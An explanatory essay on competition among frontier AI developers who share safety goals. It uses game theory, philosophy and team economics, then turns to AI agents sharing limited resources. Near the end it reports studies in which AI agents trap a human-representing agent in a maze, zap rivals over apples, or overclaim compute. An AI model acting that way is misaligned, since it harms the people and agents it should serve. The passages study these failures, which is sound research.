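# Cooperation and rivalry among AI developers that share safety goals but compete for scarce resources

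## Who the developers are, what they say they share, and what they compete for

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say they want advanced AI to arrive without catastrophe. Companies at or near the highest current level of capability are called frontier developers, and the best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also compete for specialised chips, researchers, investors' money and a lead over one another. Economists and game theorists have long studied whether parties that share a goal can still come into conflict over the means, and in 2026 this became a practical question for the AI industry.

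On 28 July 2026, employees of these rival companies published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people had signed by the next day. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Nolan noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

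The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on the first day, also under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. Almost half of its 1,134 signers, 533, came from Anthropic, with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 signers had withheld their names. The count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. These numbers show that people at competing companies share the worry, but not how common it is inside any one company, and signing doesn't commit a signer's employer to anything.

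Still, the statement seems odd. People who agree about a danger, including some who run the companies creating it, say that competition among those companies makes it hard for any of them to act alone.

### The developers and their stated aims

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis. It describes its staff as working to build the next generation of AI systems "safely and responsibly". Its *Finding humour in AI* states the mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

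OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, commits in its Charter to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled even if its work only helps someone else achieve it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a company that legally binds itself to a public purpose alongside profit. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. One of the company values in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* is a "race to the top", in which developers compete to build the safest systems.

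Some smaller developers have similar aims. Safe Superintelligence, whose best-known figure is Ilya Sutskever, says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Even though it was founded on the safety goal alone, it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

The leaders of these companies acknowledge that competition works against the goal. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Despite their rivalry, OpenAI and Anthropic have at times tested each other's models before release, according to a March article in Fortune (2026) about the feud between their chief executives.

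Professed goals may differ from real ones. OpenAI has filed a US tax form for non-profit organisations nine times, and Fortune (2026) found in February that the company had changed its mission statement on the form six times, dropping every reference to safety in the 2025 form. This shows that the official wording of a goal can change, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's real goals than it first seems, since Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that powerful systems must remain safe and under human control.

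Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that American AI companies fear competition more than their own technology, and that talk of dangerous superintelligence might win them a truce with each other and protection from China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead, so a leading company could call for one out of self-interest as well as sincere concern for safety, and the call alone can't prove or disprove that concern.

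Nobody outside the companies can determine whether the developers are sincere about safety, and the executives, staff and investors within a company may not all want the same thing. It is more useful to ask whether sincere developers would still race. If they would, replacing insincere leaders with sincere ones would not end the race, and its causes must lie elsewhere. One possible cause is that the developers all need the same resources.

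### What they compete for

A resource is rival when one party's use of it takes it away from another, as with a sandwich but not a recipe. Most of what a frontier developer needs is rival, including compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models.

| Resource | Rival? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | A chip that trains one company's model cannot train another's at the same moment |
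| Electricity | Yes | Two data centres cannot draw the same megawatt |
| Researchers | Yes | An hour of work for one employer is an hour lost to the others |
| Capital | Yes | An investor can spend each dollar once |
| Customers | Partly | A customer can buy from two suppliers, but out of one budget |
| Lead time | Yes | One developer's months ahead are another's months behind |
| Influence on rules | Partly | Rivals can lobby together for a rule that suits both, or against each other |
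| Published safety methods | No | Any number of developers can use the same method at once |

The resources developers compete for differ in whether their supply can grow. Factories can produce more chips and universities can train more researchers, though slowly, so a shortage of either may ease. It is less clear whether the supply of capital can grow. When Anthropic filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, analysts argued that going first could be decisive because investors might not want to buy into two big AI listings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). On that view, the available capital was fixed for the moment, so money raised by one company would be unavailable to the other.

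Developers also compete for lead time, the interval by which one is ahead of the next. Lead time is zero-sum, because if A is three months ahead of B, then B is three months behind A, and no investment can put both in front. A safety goal can itself give a developer a reason to seek a lead. OpenAI's Charter says that the company must be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence how AGI changes society, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Two developers could both seek a lead for this reason in good faith, even though only one can have it.

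Developers also compete for influence on rules, but rivals can pool it when they want the same rule. Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), described the two companies as fierce competitors for customers who were giving policymakers in Washington the same warning about powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Tighter scrutiny of these models would help both companies and hurt third parties. (Willison records that Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban on them.) Two developers cannot pool their influence when each wants a rule that burdens the other.

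A published safety method is the clearest non-rival item on the list. If Anthropic describes a way to detect deception in a model and OpenAI adopts it, Anthropic can still use it. In its Charter, OpenAI expects security concerns to reduce its publishing in general but to make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important.

A developer can share a safety method and still use it, but producing the method takes researchers' time and compute that could otherwise go to the next model. Some safety methods also make a product more reliable and easier to sell, so sharing them may reduce the developer's lead.

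### Payoffs, equilibria and two games

The leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, as Huamani and Chan observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), just after several of the companies' chief executives had called for a slower pace. What each company gains or loses by slowing depends on what the others do, and game theory can describe this compactly.

A payoff is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome. It is not the same as profit, because it includes other things the party cares about, such as safety. Suppose developers A and B must each choose one of two formats for reporting accidents. Reports are useful only if the formats match, and format X is slightly better. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. All the numbers here and below are invented.

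| | B picks format X | B picks format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A picks format X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A picks format Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both parties using X is an equilibrium, because a party that switches alone falls from 3 to 0. Both using Y is also an equilibrium, because a party that switches alone falls from 2 to 0. Both would prefer to be using X, so an equilibrium need not be the best outcome available. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either party gains by switching.

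The two developers in this table want the same thing, but they can still end up with nothing if they choose without talking to each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination, a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. It reserves the word "conflict" for failures between agents whose goals differ. The paper is about AI agents, but the distinction applies equally to companies.

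The choice between slowing down and racing can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The name comes from a story about two suspects who can each get a shorter sentence by testifying against the other.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

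If developer B slows, developer A gets 3 points for slowing and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for slowing and 1 for racing. Racing is therefore one point better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

Change one number and the game is different. Suppose that racing past a rival who has slowed is worth 2 instead of 4.

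| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's image of hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Cooperating now gives a party its best outcome if the other cooperates and its worst if the other does not. There are two equilibria, one where both slow and one where both race, and trust determines which one the parties reach. If A puts the chance that B will slow at *p*, then slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half.

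A joint slowdown is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose developer A faces four others, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of slowing, and that just one of them racing is enough to undo the benefit of the rest slowing. The chance that all four slow is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so A should race even though it thinks each one will probably slow.

Which of the two games the developers are in depends on whether a developer whose rivals have really slowed would rather join them or pull ahead. Sincere concern about catastrophe makes pulling ahead less attractive, since a disaster would hit the winner too. The customers, capital and lead time that a lone racer could gain make it more attractive. Axios called the developers' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while whoever slows alone risks defeat. But that is true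 of both games, since slowing alone earns 0 in either table. The signers' phrase about competitive pressure also fits both games, as does the comment that the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao left beside the statement, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios, the signers and Gao don't say which a developer would prefer once its rivals had slowed.

What would help depends on whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, it could solve most of the problem by raising *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would not help, because A gains by racing even when it is certain that B will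 slow, so the payoffs have to change. In the table above, any penalty for racing larger than one point would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

Experts told Nolan that the companies were looking for neutral, government-backed guidance to verify that a slowdown was really happening and to hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

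## When a shared goal rules out conflict and when it does not

In a prisoner's dilemma between AI developers, each gains by racing ahead when the other slows down. If both want advanced AI to arrive safely, it isn't obvious why either would gain from this. The answer depends on whether "wanting the same thing" means that they rank every possible outcome in the same order or that each wants the same kind of thing for itself.

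### Two ways of wanting the same thing

Kant illustrated the difference in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with a story about two rulers. Francis I of France supposedly pledged to the Holy Roman emperor Charles V, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both wanted Milan, but each wanted it for himself, and they fought several wars over it. Kant was answering philosophers who thought that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal law because everyone has it. He replied that each person desires "his private welfare", which agrees with other people's selfish purposes only by accident, so a law telling everyone to pursue it would produce the opposite of harmony.

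More than a century earlier, Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that two people become enemies if they desire the same thing, "which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy". The argument applies only when the thing they want cannot be shared. Hobbes added that people are roughly equal in ability, which gives each some hope of getting what they want. He listed three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people fight for gain; diffidence, or mistrust, which makes them fight for safety; and glory, which makes them fight for reputation. He thought rulers behave the same way, since they keep forts, garrisons and spies along their borders even when nobody is fighting.

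Game theorists express Kant's distinction through how agents rank outcomes. Hammond and colleagues call two agents' goals symmetric when both want the same prize but only one can win it. In a common-interest game, all parties must rank every outcome in the same order, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. Real teammates rarely meet this standard, since each may also want to be the one who scores the winning point.

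An AI developer might want advanced AI to be built safely, or it might want to be the one that builds it safely. The table shows how developers with each goal would rank three outcomes.

| Outcome | A or B, wanting it built safely | A, wanting to be the one | B, wanting to be the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds safely | Best | Best | Second |
| B succeeds safely | Best | Second | Best |
| Catastrophe | Worst | Worst | Worst |

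Francis and Charles had opposite interests in Milan. Two developers that each want to be the one to succeed have much closer interests, because they agree about what to avoid and disagree only about how to rank the two best outcomes. Rival developers therefore share a safety goal, even though their preferences aren't identical.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. The same terms apply to goals. The goal "that there be less coercion" is agent-neutral, while the goal "that I do not coerce anyone" is agent-relative. Someone with the second goal would refuse to coerce one person even to prevent several others from being coerced.

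As this example shows, an agent-relative goal need not be selfish, and a safety goal can be agent-relative too. A developer that wants its own models never to cause a disaster has a different goal from one that wants no one's models to cause a disaster, and the first developer might spend much less on helping a rival fix a flaw.

### Why identical rankings exclude a prisoner's dilemma

Two parties that rank all outcomes alike can't be in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, A prefers defecting while B cooperates to both cooperating, but B prefers both cooperating, so the two must rank those outcomes differently.

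1. Start with both slowing. In a prisoner's dilemma A gains by racing instead, so A ranks "only A races" above "both slow". B has the same ranking, so B agrees.
2. Once A is racing, B gains by racing too. B therefore ranks "both race" above "only A races", and A agrees.
3. It follows that both rank "both race" above "both slow". But in a prisoner's dilemma both prefer "both slow", which is a contradiction.

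The proof works because when two parties rank outcomes identically, any switch that helps one also helps the other. In the prisoner's dilemma the rankings differ, so A's switch to racing helps A and hurts B.

In Parfit's more general argument, a theory is directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, their aims will be worse achieved than if nobody does. An agent-neutral theory, which gives everyone the same aims, can't fail in this way. If people's acts together produce the best outcome, nobody could have improved it by acting differently, so each has already done what the common aim requires.

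People who share an aim can still fail to coordinate, as with the two accident-report formats. In one of Parfit's examples, two people with the same aim each choose among three acts.

| | You do 1 | You do 2 | You do 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I do 1 | Third-best | Bad | Bad |
| I do 2 | Bad | Second-best | Equal-best |
| I do 3 | Bad | Equal-best | Bad |

If both do 1, neither can improve matters alone, and they are stuck with the third-best outcome. They would do better if one did 2 and the other did 3, but the aim doesn't determine who should do which. Parfit concludes that the common aim is indeterminate. It may fail to lead people to the best outcomes, though it doesn't lead them away from those outcomes. Communication can usually solve this problem. Hammond and colleagues point out that one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie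 and the followers have no reason to deviate.

People with agent-relative aims can do worse by each pursuing their own. Suppose that you and I can each either promote our own aim or do more for the other's, and that neither of us can influence what the other chooses. Each of us does better by promoting our own aim, whatever the other does, but if we both do so, both aims are achieved less well than if we had each helped the other. This prisoner's dilemma doesn't require selfishness. Parfit notes that it also arises when people do what is better for their families or those they love.

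Even pure altruism can be self-defeating, because it gives people different aims, with A trying to help B and B trying to help A. Suppose each of two altruists can either keep a benefit of 3 or give the other a benefit of 1. Both give, so each ends up with 1 instead of 3. Almeida (1999) observes that it would seem irrational for a group facing a prisoner's dilemma to adopt either egoism or altruism as its governing principle, whereas agent-neutral pursuit of individual benefit, which gives everyone the same aim, avoids the problem.

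Philosophers still dispute how far Parfit's argument extends. In *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, Budolfson (2024) argues that morality can fail in this way too. The three-step proof doesn't depend on the answer, since it assumes only that A and B have the same ranking.

### Scarcity within a team

Economists have used the theory of teams to study groups whose members rank outcomes the same way but don't have enough of something to go round. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) introduced the team as a particularly simple form of organisation, and Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory in a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information.

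The members of such a team need no reward for cooperating because, as Pratt and Zeckhauser write in *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, they have an automatic incentive to do what is best for the team. The economist Theodore Groves likewise writes that the standard team problem involves no incentive problem, because there is no conflict of interest. The remaining problem is one of information.

*Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) applied the theory to a scarce resource. In its simplest model, one manager divides a limited supply among several enterprises, each with its own manager, who knows its needs best. All the managers want to maximise the same weighted total of output.

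In a simplified version with invented numbers, two research groups in one company share 10 racks of chips. With *K* racks, the first group produces 16*K* − *K*², which is highest at 8 racks. The second produces 8*K* − *K*², which is highest at 4. Together they could use 12 racks, two more than they have.

Total output is highest, at 78, when the first group gets 7 racks and the second gets 3. A manager who doesn't know the groups' needs might give each group 5 racks, which produces only 70. Honest reports from the groups would let the manager reach 78, and if both groups care only about the total, neither has any reason to misreport its needs.

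Now suppose the second group cares only about its own output. It tells the manager that its output would be highest at 6 racks, when the true figure is 4. The manager believes this and gives it 4 racks instead of 3. The second group's output rises from 15 to 16, while the first group's falls from 63 to 60. The number of racks and what each group could do with them are the same as before, so the conflict comes from the change in the second group's goal and not from scarcity alone.

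Groves and Radner found that a team can allocate a scarce resource with little communication. In their model, the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise manager replies with a demand. This one exchange works as well as having the enterprise managers send complete information about their production. Its percentage loss, compared with a team in which everyone knows everything, shrinks towards zero as the number of enterprises grows. The exact results depend on output being quadratic, as in the two formulas above.

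The paper deliberately leaves out what would induce managers to report honestly. Groves and Radner mention that suitable definitions of each enterprise's profit could do this, but someone would need the authority to set those definitions. A company can set them for its own divisions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no common owner who could do so.

### Two labs that can be careful or fast

Real developers probably fall between a perfect team and two kings who both want Milan, which only one can have. A small example with invented numbers illustrates how much rivalry it takes to make developers with a shared goal race each other.

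Two labs, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The chance of a safe outcome is 0.9 if both are careful, 0.8 if one is fast and 0.6 if both are fast. A safe outcome is worth 1 to each lab, whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize worth *b*. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If the labs make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If only one is fast, it has a 0.8 chance of winning.

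The prize *b* is how much more a lab values its own safe success than an equally safe success by its rival. It may include money, reputation and influence over how people use the technology. If *b* is 0, the labs rank the outcomes identically.

A lab's average payoff is the chance of a safe outcome times what that outcome is worth to the lab on average. If both labs are careful, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 0.5*b*), or 0.9 + 0.45*b*. Payoffs in the other cases are calculated the same way.

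| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.9 + 0.45*b* | 0.9 + 0.45*b* |
| Only A fast | 0.8 + 0.64*b* | 0.8 + 0.16*b* |
| Only B fast | 0.8 + 0.16*b* | 0.8 + 0.64*b* |
| Both fast | 0.6 + 0.3*b* | 0.6 + 0.3*b* |

Suppose first that B is careful. A gains by going fast if 0.8 + 0.64*b* is more than 0.9 + 0.45*b*, which is true when *b* is above 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. The numerator is the loss of safety from A's haste, and the denominator is the increase in A's chance of winning safely.

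If B is fast, A gains by going fast too when 0.6 + 0.3*b* is more than 0.8 + 0.16*b*, that is, when *b* is above 0.20/0.14, or about 1.43. The two thresholds separate three regimes, and the next table gives one lab's payoffs at a value of *b* from each.

| Stake *b* | Both careful | It alone is fast | It alone is careful | Both fast | Equilibrium | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
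| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.66 | Both careful | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 0.90 | One fast, one careful | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 1.12 | 1.20 | Both fast | 0.6 |

Below 0.53, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so the labs don't have to trust each other or make an agreement, even though each would still prefer to win.

When *b* is between 0.53 and 1.43, each lab wants to be the only fast one. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A lab does well if it can convince its rival that it won't slow down, but it is dangerous for both labs to try this. In another equilibrium, each lab chooses at random, and when *b* is 1 each goes fast 60 per cent of the time. The chance of a safe outcome is then about 0.74, which is lower than if the labs had settled which of them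 would be fast.

When *b* is above 1.43, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *b* is 2, they both go fast and get 1.20 instead of the 1.80 they could have had. Both still want a safe outcome and would get nothing from a catastrophe, but by going fast they raise the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 40 per cent.

A shared goal prevents conflict only while each party has much less to gain from beating the others than from achieving the goal. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on the same road. The cars' goals are practically identical because both would lose so much in a collision and gain so little from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

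Whether *b* is small is easier to judge when it is translated into the risk a lab would accept. Suppose a lab could choose between a certain safe success by its rival and a gamble between its own safe success and a catastrophe. It would accept up to about a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe at the first threshold and about 59 per cent at the second. People who sincerely fear a catastrophe would hardly take such gambles, so with these numbers sincere developers should both be careful.

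But the thresholds depend heavily on how much danger speed adds. Suppose one lab going fast lowers the chance of a safe outcome only from 0.90 to 0.89. Going fast against a careful rival then benefits a lab once *b* is above about 0.04. A lab with that stake would accept only about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe in the same gamble. Even developers that care far more about safety than about winning could race if each thought its own haste added very little danger.

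The result also depends on whether the first or the second lab to go fast adds more danger. In the main example, the first reduces safety by 0.1 and the second by another 0.2. If the first instead reduces it by 0.2 and the second by 0.1, the middle regime becomes a stag hunt instead of a game of chicken for *b* between about 0.63 and 1.82. Trust could then prevent the race, whereas in chicken a lab that is sure its rival will be careful has a reason to go fast.

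Sharing the prize would also reduce the rivalry without shrinking the prize, because less of it would depend on winning. If *b* is 2 and the winner gives the loser 30 per cent of the prize, a safe win is worth 2.4 and a safe loss 1.6. Going fast against a careful rival then brings 1.79, slightly less than the 1.80 from being careful, so both labs stay careful.

The example is much simpler than economists' full race models, which let developers choose how much to spend on safety instead of picking one of two speeds. The example also awards the prize only if the outcome is safe, but a lab that could collect revenue for years before a catastrophe would have more reason to go fast.

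The example also simplifies by having the labs choose only once. Parfit doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a true prisoner's dilemma, because each country could see and respond to the weapons that the other deployed. The dilemma fitted secret research better. He thought that cases involving a few corporations often aren't true dilemmas either, because what one does may affect what the others do. There are only a few frontier developers, and they can see each other's product launches, though not all of each other's research. A developer that slows down might therefore lead others to slow down, which the example doesn't allow for.

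### Wanting to win for the sake of safety

Suppose that A has no stake in winning and that B's stake is 2. B goes fast whatever A does. A gets 0.8 by staying careful and 0.6 by going fast, so it stays careful and lets B win four times out of five. Yet frontier developers say that competition makes it hard for them to slow down alone. This may be because their stakes in winning are larger than their stated goals suggest. But a developer might also want to win because it thinks AI would be safer if it won. The two-lab example excludes this motive, since the chance of a safe outcome in that example doesn't depend on who wins.

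A developer may want to win as a means to something else or as an end in itself. OpenAI's Charter seems to treat winning as a means, since the company seeks the cutting edge to gain influence. A developer that wants to win only for safety should stop wanting to once it is convinced that a rival would develop AI more safely, but one that sees winning as an end would still want to win. Until then, the two may behave in exactly the same way.

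If two developers have the same agent-neutral goal and the same beliefs, they will agree about which of them should lead. Both conditions are needed, and Radner's definition of a team includes both common interests and common beliefs. Two developers that want to win purely for the sake of safety can conflict only if their beliefs differ, for instance if each thinks it is the safest.

Hobbes described how people with modest desires could still come to seek power. Someone who mistrusts others, he wrote, has no more reasonable protection than "anticipation", which means mastering them until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a threat. He thought that even those who would be happy "within modest bounds" must do this, because they couldn't survive for long by defence alone. Unlike Hobbes's people, who are protecting themselves, a developer might be trying to protect everyone, but its rivals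 would see much the same behaviour and might respond in the same way.

Winning also has to achieve something, as it does in a fictional scenario from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). A lab called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence, after its researchers have thought hard about how to make AI serve human wellbeing. It sells the algorithm at a reasonable price, which discourages others from developing their own, so the researchers' intentions shape most or all human-level AI. The researchers are trustworthy, and power doesn't corrupt them.

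Hendrycks considers this story highly improbable because, even if some developers build altruistic AI systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. If he is right, being first gives a developer much less control over what comes later than the OpenMind story suggests, which weakens the safety case for winning. Some of that case remains, because a leading developer could still influence regulation or show that a safety method works, even if the developer doesn't dominate the industry for good. This weaker case is closer to what OpenAI's Charter claims.

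In the two-lab example, a lab that goes fast alone lowers the chance of a safe outcome by ten percentage points, whatever its motive. Going fast also raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, but racing is worthwhile only if that increase adds more than ten points to the chance of a safe outcome. If both labs believe strongly enough that their own victory would be safer, both will go fast. The chance of a safe outcome could then be as low as 0.6, even though neither lab wants to win for its own sake.

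## AI agents with the same goal and one limited resource

Two companies that share a safety goal rarely want exactly the same outcomes. AI agents, which are programs that act towards a goal on their own, can have goals that match much more closely. A company can run several copies of one language model with the same instructions, and it then doesn't matter to the goal which copy succeeds. If these agents still waste a resource they all need, rivalry can't be the cause.

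### Four agents and a server with three places

Suppose four agents work on one project, and every minute each has a task to run on a shared server. The server can handle three requests at a time. If four arrive together, it crashes and all four tasks fail. The agents care only about how many tasks get done in total, but they can't communicate and nobody has told them who should go first.

If each agent sends its request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the server receives 4*p* requests on average. All four arrive together with probability *p*⁴, in which case the server crashes and completes none of them. The expected number of completed tasks is therefore 4*p* − 4*p*⁴, which peaks at about 1.89 when *p* is about 0.63. If the agents took turns waiting, one each minute, the server would complete 3.

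Of the 1.11 tasks lost per minute, crashes account for about 0.47 and empty places for about 0.64, so the agents lose more by holding back than by colliding. No agent can raise the total number of completed tasks by changing only its own behavior. When the other three each send requests with probability 0.63, all three do so about a quarter of the time. An agent that always adds its own request completes one more task three-quarters of the time, but the other quarter of the time it crashes the server and destroys the other three tasks, so the average gain is zero.

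If each agent cared only about its own task and lost nothing when a request failed, sending would never be worse than waiting, so all four would send every minute and the server would complete nothing. Sharing a goal raises the output to an average of 1.89 requests a minute, but reaching 3 requires the agents to agree on how to divide the places.

AI agents with the same goal can still miscoordinate over a limited resource, and experience alone may not fix the problem. After a crash, every agent sees the same bad result and can't tell from it which of them should have waited.

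Random choice wastes less capacity in large groups, where chance variations tend to cancel out. With 400 agents and 300 places under the same rules, the best probability is about 0.70 and the server completes about 276 tasks, or 92 per cent of its capacity, compared with 63 per cent for four agents. But the calculation assumes that the agents choose independently, and copies of one model that see the same information might all reach the same decision. In the four-agent case, either all or none would then send a request, and the server would complete nothing.

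### Paying to take a resource from an ally

Agents can also waste a resource by competing to control it. Resource contention is the loss that results when several users claim the same limited resource at once, even if none means to harm the others. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) treats it as a kind of coordination failure, in which agents clash "despite having potentially compatible goals".

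In Manheim's model, each agent has limited funds and spends part of them on bidding for a fixed resource. Agent *i*, which bids *c*ᵢ, receives the share

*R*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / (sum of all agents' bids)

and can spend the rest of its funds on putting the resource to use. Its goal is

*G*ᵢ = Σₙ *U*ᵢ,ₙ(*s*ₙ, *R*ₙ),

where *n* runs over the uses of the resource, *s*ₙ is the spending on a use, *R*ₙ is the amount of the resource that goes to it, and *U* is the value that agent *i* places on the result. The sum covers what all the agents do with the resource, so agent *i* benefits when another agent uses it well. Bidding only moves the resource from one agent to another, whereas spending on its use can benefit everyone.

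Manheim distinguishes two versions of this problem. In unintended resource contention, the agents may value uses of the resource differently, and neither anticipates that their plans will clash. In unnecessary resource contention, the agents all have the same reward function but still overspend on bids because they don't coordinate.

The second claim is puzzling, since an agent gains nothing by taking a resource from another that would use it equally well. Manheim refers to results in welfare economics rather than deriving the overspending from the formulas. An example with invented numbers suggests what has to go wrong for agents to overspend. Two agents have 10 coins each, and each agent's output is its share of the resource times the coins it has left. Both want to maximize total output. If each bids 0.1 coins, each gets half of the resource and has 9.9 coins left, for a total output of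 9.9.

Now suppose that neither agent knows the other's goal, and each counts any share it fails to win as lost. Each then bids to maximise its own output. The bids settle at 3⅓ coins each, because neither agent can then raise its output by changing its bid. Total output falls to about 6.7, a third less than before. With five such agents, each would bid about 4.4 coins and total output would be about 5.6.

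The agents want the same thing in both cases, but in the second case they don't know it. Agents that rank outcomes identically can't be in a prisoner's dilemma, so telling them that they share a goal would be enough to give each a reason to cut its bid immediately. Two selfish agents would keep bidding 3⅓ coins however well they understood each other.

Differences between the agents make the problem harder. Manheim notes that a less capable agent can harm its own goal by winning a resource and then using it badly. An agent that overrates its own ability would do this while trying to serve that goal, much like a developer that wrongly believes it is the safest. Manheim gives research funding as a human example. Scientists may all benefit from work in every field, but they value the fields differently, and the effort they put into winning grants leaves less for research. Manheim writes that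 this is sometimes enough to cause a net loss.

### When goals are unrelated

Many agents have unrelated goals, rather than identical or opposed ones. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated this case with two agents in a maze of 31 cells. They gave each agent many randomly drawn goals and averaged how well it could do from each position. This average is the position's instrumental value, a measure of how useful the position is to an agent whatever its final goal turns out to be.

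Harris and simonsdsuo then compared the two agents' values and found a negative correlation, which means that positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. They had given the agents statistically independent goals, so one might have expected a correlation of about 0. If the agents had always had the same goal, the correlation would have been 1, because both would have collected the same rewards at the same moments.

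In some runs the agents could occupy the same cell, and in others they couldn't, which made each cell a rival resource.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Making the cells rival reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better by keeping out of each other's way. But it increased conflict between far-sighted agents, because the one representing a powerful AI could wait near a dead-end corridor and trap the one representing a human. This option became valuable fairly abruptly as the researchers lengthened the agents' planning horizon.

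*Summary of the sequence* concludes that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete unless someone actively tries to align them. The simulation supports this for one maze and one very unequal pair of agents. The "human" learned to act as if it were alone, and the "AI" then learned its best response to that fixed behaviour. The simulation doesn't cover two agents that share a goal without knowing it, as in the bidding example, because the AI never has to guess what the human will do.

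### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers tested AI agents on shared resources before language models were good enough to take part. In DeepMind's Gathering game, which Leibo and colleagues published in 2017, two agents collected apples and could temporarily remove each other with a beam. They learned to use the beam more when apples were scarce. In GovSim, a benchmark that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in at most 54 per cent of cases. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because they are weak evidence of how current models behave.

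Of the more recent experiments, a test of "competitive resource overreach" in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving agents a shared goal. Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and voice, shared a server with 20 teraflops of computing power (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the requests totaled 20 or less, the agents got what they asked for. Otherwise, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)². If all five asked for 8, the total would be 40 and each would get only 2, which is half of what each would get if all five asked for 4.

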